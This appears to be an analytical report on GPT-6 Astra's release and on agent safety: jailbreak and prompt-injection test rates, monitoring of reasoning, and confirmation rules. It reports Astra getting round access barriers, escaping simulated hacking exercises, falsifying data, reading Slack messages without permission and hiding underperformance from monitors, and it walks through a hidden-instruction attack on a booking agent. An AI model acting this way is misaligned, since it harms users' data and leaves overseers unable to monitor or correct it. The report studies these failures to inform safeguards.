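| Isolation, encryption and access controls inside OpenAI | Both | They do not protect customers' systems |

Restricted access makes the largest measured difference to what users can get from Astra. In ordinary use, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Under Daybreak Blue, a programme for people and organisations that OpenAI has vetted for defensive work, it completed 92 per cent. Defenders use such demonstrations to decide which flaws to fix first. Both kinds of access use the same model, so much of the protection depends on OpenAI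 approving the right people and on those people keeping their accounts secure.

A separate system monitors Astra's reasoning and actions to catch unauthorised actions that other safeguards fail to prevent. It can pause or end a conversation when it detects a serious problem. Because it runs alongside Astra and does not approve each action first, OpenAI warns that harm can occur before it intervenes. Its powers also vary by product. For some requests made through OpenAI's programming interface, the monitor can send an alert but cannot pause the conversation, because it cannot link one request to the next.

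OpenAI says it set this monitor cautiously. It warned users to expect interruptions to legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. This means it accepted more false positives to miss less misuse, but the system card doesn't give the false-positive rate or the miss rate for customers' use.

### How well do the safeguards prevent misuse?

Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. It also refused 98.2 per cent of severe biological requests, compared with 10.3 per cent for Sol. These gaps exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI had built the attacks to defeat its earlier models. To check that Astra had not simply learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an automated attacker that it had not used in training.

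OpenAI ran this test on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the released product, so the 8.5 per cent miss rate covers only one safeguard. If the classifiers caught nine in ten of the attacks the model missed, fewer than 1 per cent of all attacks would succeed, but if they caught only half, more than 4 per cent would. The product's miss rate depends on whether attacks that get past the model also tend to get past the classifiers.

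OpenAI also tested the model and its safeguards together. No previously reported cyber jailbreak produced a qualifying exploit on OpenAI's benchmark. Searches for new methods found jailbreaks that could be used to get the model's help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. Four private companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see more of the safeguards' decisions than ordinary users can.

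This is better evidence about the released product than the 91.5 per cent, but it consists mainly of unsuccessful searches. OpenAI expects that some jailbreaks that work across many kinds of request still exist, and it aims to make them slow and expensive to find. One part of its automated search used about 200,000 hours of graphics-chip time, a considerable effort, but OpenAI has not said how much effort an attacker should need for the risk to count as small enough.

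### Does Astra stay within its instructions?

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the same hacking evaluation and added decoy systems that a well-behaved model should leave alone, however often it fails at its assigned task. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4 per cent of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. In another test, where a safety check had just refused the model permission for an action, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs and Astra never did. Astra did try to get round ordinary barriers, such as "access denied" messages, in 19 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent for Sol.

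The largest test was closer to everyday work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new one. Another model simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI's monitor then rated the results for severity from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not expect the action, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and would strongly object to it.

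Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol, and neither model received a 4. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra used a service's secret key to read Slack messages without permission. Astra's rate was about one flag in 1,600 tasks. OpenAI calls this very low, but a company that gave Astra 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about six flags daily. OpenAI also cautions that outside customers' work may differ from its employees'.

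Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. That does not seem to explain Astra's improvement over Sol, which was slightly larger when OpenAI excluded those tasks. It is harder to rule out that the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, because it relied partly on the models' written reasoning and Astra's reveals less. For this to account for the whole difference, the monitor would have to be less than half as good at catching Astra as at catching Sol. That is unlikely for deleting data, which shows up in the model's actions, but more plausible for deception.

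Outside testing was less reassuring. On 28 September, after the release, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Astra went outside simulated hacking exercises and behaved maliciously more often than previous OpenAI models. The exercises had apparent internet access and were set where earlier attempts had failed. The institute looked for supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on. Astra went outside the exercise and behaved maliciously in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

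That finding conflicts with the claim that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. Astra obeyed explicit prohibitions well in both sets of tests, but it showed restraint around OpenAI's decoys and not in a different situation with an unstated limit. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and the Institute cautions that it does not yet know how much this affected the results.

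Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo had only three days for testing. At the highest reasoning setting, about half of Astra's runs included a stated suspicion that it was being tested, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

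### Why monitoring became harder

OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Astra writes less of this reasoning than Sol did and sometimes writes none. Astra can also do more without written reasoning. The AI Security Institute estimated its time horizon on maths problems solved this way at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data.

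Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens long (tokens are words or parts of words), Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and the earlier GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. A model that can follow such instructions might also be able to keep evidence of misbehaviour out of its reasoning.

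OpenAI tested whether its monitors could detect deliberate underperformance by telling Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which also sees actions, caught almost none from either model. If Astra tried to underperform secretly, OpenAI wrote, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This matters for the release decision because some of Astra's lower risk ratings depend on its scoring below a threshold in tests.

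The results for sabotage were better. A specialised monitor that could see both reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt, and OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The production monitor was less reliable, and sometimes did not give sabotage the top priority that would alert security staff.

OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. There was at least one exception, a version of the decoy test in which OpenAI told Astra to attack the decoy and mentioned that a monitor would read its reasoning, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote much less, and the monitor caught fewer of its successful attacks.

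OpenAI released Astra anyway, but promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not say what the limit is, which measurement it applies to, or how good the new evidence would have to be, so an outsider cannot tell whether releasing the next model would break the promise. OpenAI said it would share more in the coming months, but it already had measurements from which to set a limit. For example, it could have promised not to release a model if its production monitor missed more than one in 20 acts of sabotage in a named test.

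### Does the argument justify the release?

OpenAI argues that the main protection against unauthorised action is good alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developer intends. Monitoring is a second layer, so OpenAI thinks it can tolerate weaker monitoring if alignment has improved. This argument is less convincing because the two are not independent. OpenAI's confidence in Astra's alignment comes partly from monitors that read its reasoning, and from evaluations that Astra more often suspects are tests. As the reasoning becomes less informative, both the monitoring and the evidence for good alignment become weaker.

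Most of the case also compares Astra with Sol, whose agents took part in the July break-in. Doing better than Sol is welcome, but the framework sets a different standard. A more capable model can also do more damage when it fails, so halving the number of serious failures lowers the risk only if the average failure is less than twice as harmful as before.

The tests of jailbreak refusal, decoys, refused permissions and access barriers all left out the production safeguards. They are therefore useful for judging the model itself, and customers should be safer than the raw figures suggest, but they provide no evidence that the safeguards work. For misuse, the tests of the whole product provide some of that evidence. For unauthorised action, OpenAI tested its production monitor on simulated sabotage inside the company, but published no comparable result for the version that monitors customers'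 agents.

Testing did not cover all of Astra's behaviour. In internal testing, OpenAI's staff noticed Astra's agents contacting other agents working for the same user, but OpenAI says that none of its measurements capture how often this happens. The coding simulation replayed only the last turn of each task, so it would probably miss trouble that builds up over days among many agents, as happened in July. The AI Security Institute did not complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent.

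Releasing the model to ordinary users with restricted cyber functions was defensible, since OpenAI had delayed it, added several layers of protection and published results that count against its own case. But OpenAI did not publish an estimate of the remaining probability of severe harm, or say what probability would have been too high. The public evidence therefore supports the claim that the model is safer than Sol in most respects much better than the claim that its risks were "sufficiently minimised".

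### What the UK's December test adds

Outside evidence for the Critical rating was mixed at first. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 39 per cent of the company's hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for Sol, but none at the highest level. It also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

On 1 December the UK's AI Security Institute published a stronger result in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, compromised it in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one, and that Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can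 GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing.

The Institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The result therefore supports OpenAI's judgement that Astra is very capable and suggests that a failure of its safeguards could be harmful, but it doesn't show how often the safeguards fail.

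Critical is OpenAI's top rating, so a further rise in hacking ability would not raise the model's rating. Possible victims also have to do some of the work of limiting the harm. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. The Institute would have to repeat the test with the safeguards on to learn how much risk remains in the product that OpenAI sells.

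## What failure rates do companies accept in agents that act for users?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework deals with harm to thousands of people, so it does not cover an agent that sends one person's bank statements to a thief. Developers seldom write down how much of such everyday harm they will accept. But they test how often their agents fail, publish many of the results, and then release the agents. A company that releases an agent after seeing it fail one test in 500 has accepted at least that failure rate under the test's conditions.

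The most detailed figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to divert an agent from its user's task by hiding instructions in content the agent will read.

### How a web page can mislead an agent

Suppose a woman asks an agent to find a holiday flat and gives it access to her email so it can check which dates suit her friends. One listing contains hidden instructions, in white text on a white background, for booking assistants to verify the guest's income by copying recent bank statements from her inbox into a form on the page. She can't see the instructions, but the agent reads the page's underlying text. It takes in her request and the listing as one long sequence of words, and relies on its training to avoid following instructions from the listing. If that training fails, the thief who wrote them gets her statements, and she may still get her flat without noticing the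 theft.

OpenAI gives the example of an agent that finds bank statements in a user's email and shares them with an attacker. Anthropic points out that one instruction hidden on a public page can compromise any agent that reads the page, so the attacker does not need to pick victims. The danger is greatest when an agent can both see private data and act on its user's behalf.

Filtering out suspicious phrases gives limited protection. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, tricking someone with a plausible story. For example, a request to verify a guest's income looks much like one a real letting agency might write.

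### How often current agents fail

OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an AI model it trained to attack other models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside content, compared with 96.23 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed about once in 480 attempts and Sol about once in 27. Every attempt contains an attack, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary tasks go wrong.

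OpenAI had also trained Astra against this kind of attacker. The company used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6, which became highly resistant to GPT-Red as a result, and extended the same approach for Astra. An attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often.

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, provides a partial check. It collects attacks from public contests in which people try to trick agents into leaking data, destroying it or making payments. Using 1,810 of these attacks, OpenAI reports an 8.5 per cent chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds against Astra with safeguards on, and a 27.0 per cent chance against Sol.

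Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, without additional safeguards, against an earlier set of 1,130 Gray Swan attacks and found a 2.0 per cent chance that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts. It also tested Sol and got 20.0 per cent, compared with OpenAI's figure of 27.0 per cent for the same model. The results depend so much on the set of attacks that they don't establish that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra.

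Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare whole coding products, and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, an automated check, rather than the user, decides whether each action can go ahead. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks that would have led to data theft, fraud or stolen passwords. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against Sol in OpenAI's Codex, 5.83 per cent succeeded with its similar Auto-review mode on, and 19.03 per cent succeeded with full access and no such review.

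| Agent | Test | What the rate measures | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red | Average attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red | Average attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | At least one success in 15 | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | At least one success in 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | At least one success in 15 | 20.0% |
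| Claude Opus 5, no added safeguards | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | At least one success in 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, auto mode | Trajectory Labs, 72 scenarios | Average attempt | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | Trajectory Labs, 72 scenarios | Average attempt | 5.83% |

The Trajectory Labs test was fair to OpenAI in one respect, because the attacks were developed against an older Claude model, which if anything should have made them more effective against Claude. But the testers used their own browser connection, so they did not test the protections in either company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that this version could change the results.

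Later Claude models have mostly continued the improvement. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released in October, roughly matched Anthropic's strongest models against attackers who adapt their methods. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's attacks, mainly when operating a computer through its screen.

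The cheaper model's results matter even to people who pay for the best one, because Haiku 5.5 can assist Opus 5.5 on coding tasks, and the weaker model may be the one that reads a hostile file. A safeguard can also pass a request to an older fallback model. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post on Claude Fable 5.1, the developer paddo (2026) notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests ran on the fallback model.

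### What happens over many attempts

Even a failure rate as low as 0.21 per cent can matter, because attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the two rates in the GPT-Red test, the formula gives the following results.

| Attempts | At 0.21% per attempt (Astra) | At 3.77% per attempt (Sol) |
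|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21% | 3.77% |
| 10 | 2% | 32% |
| 100 | 19% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 88% | Almost 100% |

At Astra's rate, an attacker would need about 330 independent attempts for an even chance of success. At Sol's, 18 would be enough.

Real attempts are not independent, however. In Anthropic's Gray Swan test, a single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 15 would succeed 38 per cent of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0 per cent. The gap was much larger for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without safeguards. Independent attempts at that rate would have about a 79 per cent chance of succeeding within eight tries, but the measured rate was 78.6 per cent after 200.

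This is because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 14 tasks that involved operating a computer, with 200 attack attempts on each. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.54 per cent), all on the same task. An attacker who kept trying that task would succeed about once in 13 attempts.

The formula tends to overstate the danger from someone who keeps attacking one well-defended target, but not the number of victims when one attack reaches many people. If a hidden instruction reached a million agents and succeeded 0.21 per cent of the time on average, about 2,100 users would be affected, however unevenly the risk was spread. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually know less about their target than its testers do, and that repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. This is reasonable for attacks on one company, but an attacker using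 a hostile web page needs only one attempt per visitor.

### Why zero successes in 720 attempts does not mean a zero rate

An agent with a true failure rate of 0.21 per cent would have about a 22 per cent chance of completing 720 independent attempts without a failure. Any rate above about 0.42 per cent would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time, so a perfect score is good evidence that the rate is below roughly one in 240, though it cannot show that the rate is zero.

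Even this assumes 720 separate tests, whereas Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Repeating a scenario provides some information, since an AI model can respond differently to the same text. But if an agent reliably resists a particular trick, testing it nine more times reveals very little about whether the agent would resist others. If all ten runs of each scenario always ended the same way, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the upper limit would rise from 0.42 per cent to about 4 per cent. The right limit is somewhere between those two figures.

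Opus 5's computer-use test shows how much a result can depend on the choice of scenarios. If Anthropic had happened to leave out the one vulnerable task, it would have recorded no successes in 2,600 attempts. That would look like much stronger evidence than 720 attempts, but the test would have missed a weakness that Anthropic's attacker could exploit.

The Trajectory Labs result is also weak evidence that auto mode itself reduced failures. With permission checks off and no additional safeguards, the latest Claude models failed 0.09 per cent of the time on average. An agent with that failure rate would have about an even chance of withstanding 720 independent attempts without auto mode. Anthropic's browser test, which made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios, is more informative. Attacks succeeded 3.70 per cent of the time against Opus 5 without safeguards but never with auto mode on. For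 the older Opus 4.8, auto mode cut the rate from 31.5 per cent to 0.08 per cent.

### What companies were willing to ship in 2025

Early browser agents failed far more often. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse, run code and read files from connected accounts such as Google Drive. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model, when attacked while using a visual browser, ignored irrelevant instructions 95 per cent of the time. It resisted 78 per cent of attempts to steal data already in the conversation and 67 per cent of attempts that required it to fetch the data first.

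The o3 version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent, had resisted 80 and 75 per cent of attempts at the two kinds of data theft. So OpenAI released a new agent that was slightly worse at protecting data than its predecessor and had access to more tools. OpenAI did add other protections. The agent asked for confirmation before some actions, and it paused on sensitive sites, such as banks, when the user looked away. OpenAI also added filters, restricted the agent's network access and turned off ChatGPT's memory. These protections may have stopped most of the attacks that the model missed, but OpenAI did not publish a failure rate for the whole product.

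Three months later OpenAI launched a browser, ChatGPT Atlas. The software developer Simon Willison complained most about the lack of detail on how OpenAI was dealing with prompt injection, because the launch announcement mostly referred readers to the July system card.

OpenAI calls resistance to these attacks a "hard, open problem" and expects attackers to keep developing new ones.

### Does any company publish a maximum rate?

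Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states what rate of successful prompt injection would stop it from releasing an agent. OpenAI's system card for Astra mentions a "safety bar" that the model's behaviour must meet when users make harmful requests, but gives no number for it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI added GPT-Red results to the GPT-5.6 system card only in an update on 3 August 2026.

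Anthropic came closer to a stated criterion when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. It asked whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". This standard depends on how carefully the average user reads those prompts, and Anthropic did not set a fixed limit alongside it. After Anthropic strengthened the automated check, it missed 7 per cent of a set of synthetic attacks, down from 12 per cent, and Anthropic judged this good enough to release. It cautions that these attacks were unusually malicious and that 7 per cent is not the miss rate in real use.

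xAI's one-in-20 limit on restricted queries is a published number, but it concerns users who ask for dangerous help, not web pages that mislead an agent.

Without a limit, outsiders can only infer what a company accepts from what it releases. OpenAI's release of Astra shows that the company will accept 0.21 per cent on the GPT-Red test, but not whether it would have accepted 1 per cent. An improvement in one model also doesn't become a minimum for the next. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and computer-use agent, without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic released it anyway, presumably relying on those safeguards and on the model's improvements elsewhere.

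The same is true of mistakes that involve no attacker. OpenAI tested Astra on deliberately difficult office tasks, which had ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions but could always be completed safely. With its usual rules about when to ask the user for approval, Astra caused an unwanted outcome in 3.0 per cent of the tests, compared with 8.0 per cent for Sol. Astra's figure for unauthorised transactions was 4.3 per cent. Both rates were much lower than Sol's, but OpenAI did not say what rate would have been too high.

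### The case for and against a fixed limit

If a company fixed a maximum failure rate in advance, it would find it harder to excuse a poor result by pointing to an older model that did worse, or to a safeguard that might catch what the model missed. With such a limit, OpenAI would have had to explain in July 2025 why a one-in-three failure rate on data theft was tolerable for the model alone, and what rate it required from the whole product. Limits would also help customers such as hospitals, which could demand a lower rate for an agent that reads patient records than for one that compares hotel prices.

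One of developers' three good reasons to hesitate is that attackers adapt. An agent might meet its failure limit at release and exceed it a month later, when someone finds a new trick. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security. Its own coding test only partly avoids this problem, because the attacking system had learned from earlier models and did not adapt to Opus 5. Anthropic had previously also invited people to attack its newest model live for rewards, but that programme was not ready when it published Opus 5's results.

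Tests also become too easy as models improve. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them, and Anthropic has retired one for the same reason. A limit based on such a test would soon stop restricting anything. The choice of test can also reverse the ranking of models. Of the three versions of GPT-5.6, Luna had the lowest failure rate on the GPT-Red test (2.94 per cent) and Sol the highest (3.77 per cent). On Anthropic's Gray Swan test, Luna had the highest failure rate within 15 attempts (43.9 per cent) and Sol the lowest (20.0 per cent). A 3 per cent limit on the GPT-Red test would therefore have blocked Sol and allowed Luna, while a 25 per cent limit on the Gray Swan test would have blocked Luna and allowed Sol.

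Nobody outside the companies knows how often agents encounter attacks, and the companies may not know either, since they cannot count the attacks they fail to notice. Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks a day and fails against 0.21 per cent of attacks. If one task in 10,000 contains an attack, about 77 attacks succeed each year. If one in 100 does, about 7,700 succeed. The published failure rate is the same in both cases, so limiting it would not by itself limit the harm.

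How much harm each successful attack does also matters, and a company can reduce that harm without making the model any harder to fool. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode restricts the network requests through which an agent could send private data to an attacker. Hidden instructions can still reach ChatGPT and distort its answers, according to OpenAI's help page, which Willison quotes approvingly. In the holiday flat example, the woman might get bad advice about where to stay, but her bank statements would be much harder to steal.

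These objections are strong against a permanent failure-rate limit on a single public test, but weaker against a new limit that a company sets for each release. The company would state in advance which product and safeguards it will test, and the test would use attacks that an outside group has kept secret. The company could repeat the test after release with new attacks, and restrict the agent's access if the agent failed. It would still have to estimate how often users encounter attacks, but it could publish that estimate and correct it.

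A strict limit of this kind would take a lot of testing to check. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 attacks, a tester would need to run about 3,000 independent scenarios without a failure. Trajectory Labs used 72, and Anthropic's browser test used 129. Until tests are much larger, a company could credibly promise a limit of a few per cent but could not prove that it had met one of 0.1 per cent.

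## When must an agent stop and ask its user?

Even without an attacker, an agent can do harm by misunderstanding its user. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a user who tells an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. Asking the user before paying would have taken a few seconds and prevented the loss.

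OpenAI's "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" contains early versions of most of the rules that agents now follow. It recommends that users approve an action in advance if even a small chance of error is too much, as with a large payment that nobody can reverse. Some actions, such as controlling weapons, may need to be prohibited altogether. Users can check a log of less serious actions afterwards, but these should be easier to undo than the actions that need approval. Where the user has expressed no preference, the agent should assume some obvious ones, for example that people would rather it didn't spend their money.

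Shavit and colleagues also expected that people who must approve many actions would have little time to think about each and might not know enough to judge them. Too many questions would make an agent tiresome to use. An agent might also get round a ban by emailing somebody and persuading them to take the forbidden action. The paper did not settle which actions should always need approval, or whether a minimum review time would stop people from approving everything automatically.

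### What ChatGPT agent did in 2025

ChatGPT agent involved its user in three ways. It asked for confirmation before taking an action with outside effects, such as making a purchase or sending an email. On sensitive sites, a "watch mode" required the user to supervise and paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. For logins, the user took over the browser. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, the agent took no screenshots while the user was in control, which helped protect passwords. OpenAI advised users to take over for other sensitive details too.

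In OpenAI's tests, the agent asked its user before 91.0 per cent of the actions where it should have, about the same as the o3 version of Operator (92.1 per cent). OpenAI considers 91.0 per cent an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. The agent did better on critical actions, asking before 100.0 per cent of financial transactions and changes to permissions (such as who can open a document), and before 99.9 per cent of high-stakes messages.

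These figures count only the times the agent failed to ask, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100 per cent. OpenAI didn't publish how often the agent asked unnecessarily or how many transactions the perfect score covered.

OpenAI trained the agent to refuse some tasks even if the user wanted them done, such as transferring money between accounts. It refused 89.0 per cent of these high-stakes financial tasks, down from 98 per cent for the o3 version of Operator. For the other 11 per cent, the user would have had to rely on confirmation and watch mode for protection.

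### How much a rule about asking helps

OpenAI now gives its agents a confirmation policy, which is written instructions on when to stop for the user's approval. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on deliberately difficult office tasks both with and without the policy, so the results show what such a policy can achieve.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol improved most with the policy, making unauthorised transactions in 7.4 per cent of the relevant tests, down from 38.0 per cent without it. Astra's rate was already much lower, and fell from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent. The policy did not reduce Astra's data leaks, which occurred in 4.3 per cent of tests without it and 4.5 per cent with it. One likely reason is that a purchase has an obvious point at which to ask the user, while a leak can happen in the middle of an ordinary message, where nothing prompts the agent to stop.

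The office tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so Astra's 4.3 per cent does not show that it is worse at asking than ChatGPT agent was in 2025. An agent can recognise every purchase and still wrongly conclude that its user has already agreed to one.

### What current products require

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which can operate a browser in the cloud. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* says the browser is designed to request confirmation before actions that could be hard to reverse or could create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment. By default, it also asks before visiting a new website. For a login, a second model checks the request for signs of phishing, and the user then types the password into a secure form that the model operating the browser cannot see. The session stays open for later tasks until it expires.

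A user can also connect ChatGPT directly to apps such as email. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings, ranging from asking before ChatGPT reads anything to allowing every supported action. The default allows low-risk actions, but ChatGPT may ask for confirmation before higher-risk ones or refuse them. OpenAI does not offer the most permissive setting as a standard choice for a whole account, though users may be able to select it for an individual app.

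Dots, the always-on agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026, are harder to supervise because they work without a prompt for each step. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that a dot with no assigned task looks for ways to help. During that time it can read its owner's apps but cannot send messages or change anything. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. Before a dot takes an action that could affect accounts or share information, a second model reviews it. Dots also ask the user before sensitive actions, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026).

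OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for dots, but its system card does not reproduce it, so readers cannot tell from the card exactly which actions count as sensitive. According to the card, OpenAI revised the policy after human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and sought confirmation. The revision fixed the problems in the scenarios OpenAI retested, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission. Some known vulnerabilities remained at launch. OpenAI judged this acceptable because attacks typically needed a lot of preparation, plus very permissive instructions or advanced techniques, and were often hard to reproduce.

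Anthropic's most detailed public rules are for its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out the criteria auto mode's automated check uses to decide which actions to block.

| Action | ChatGPT cloud browser | ChatGPT connected apps (default setting) | Dots | Claude Code in auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | User confirms | User may have to confirm, or ChatGPT may refuse | Second model looks for spending without approval | Check looks for the user's authorisation |
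| Message to others | User confirms if it is hard to reverse or creates a commitment | Same as for a purchase | Second model looks for messages beyond the user's instructions | Check blocks sending data to a service the user never specified |
| Deletion | User confirms if it is hard to reverse | Same as for a purchase | Second model looks for deletion beyond the user's intent | Check blocks irreversible deletion without clear authorisation |
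| Login | User fills in a secure form | User connects the account beforehand | Second model looks for misuse of credentials | Check allows normal sign-in but blocks searches for other credentials |
| Financial or legal step | User confirms, and may have to complete it | Same as for a purchase | Second model looks for agreements without approval | Check looks for the user's authorisation |

The cloud browser and Claude Code differ in whether a clear request counts as approval. If a user tells the cloud browser to book a particular hotel room, it should still ask before confirming the booking. In auto mode, Claude Code can go ahead with an action the user plainly requested, because the check is meant to catch actions the agent chose on its own. The cloud browser's rule protects users from their own mistakes as well as the agent's, but they sometimes have to repeat themselves.

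### The tests behind the rules

Most of these rules depend on whether someone can undo the action. Claude Code may edit files inside the user's project without asking, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. No one can unsend an email once the recipient has read it. Many actions can be undone only for a limited time, such as a booking that is refundable until Friday, so the agent needs the deadline as well as the rule.

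Effects on other people are a separate reason to stop, because a user who lets an agent act freely can accept the risk to their own work but not to a colleague's. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to someone else.

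The agent must also establish what the user asked for. Under Anthropic's rules, anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user approves it, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

A trust boundary separates the systems and people that the user has chosen to trust from everything else. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository the user is working in. OpenAI applies a similar idea to websites that offer ChatGPT their own tools. According to *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, instructions from a website cannot authorise ChatGPT to share information or take sensitive actions. Without this rule, a hostile page could use prompt injection to authorise its own attack.

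The amount at stake is the least precise of the tests. OpenAI's guides to the cloud browser and connected apps set no price above which a purchase needs more care, so a £5 sandwich and a £5,000 holiday come under the same rule. Yet an agent cannot apply the other tests sensibly without some idea of the stakes. Almost every email is irreversible and affects someone else, and if an agent asked about each one, its user would soon approve them without reading.

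### A worked example: "clean up old branches"

Anthropic's internal incident log includes a case in which an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches from a shared server. A branch is a separate line of work on a program. Programmers keep some branches on their own computers and others on a server the whole team uses, and many branches fall out of use.

Suppose a developer tells her agent to "clean up old branches". She has 12 branches on her laptop. Ten contain only work already in the main program, and two contain work that exists nowhere else. The server has another 30, 21 of which belong to colleagues.

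The agent can list and compare all 42 without asking, because reading changes nothing. Deleting the ten finished branches on her laptop is also low-risk, since she can easily recreate them and nobody else uses them. The only doubt is whether she asked for it. Under Anthropic's rules, even "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, so auto mode might stop the agent here, though many people would think she had asked for the deletion.

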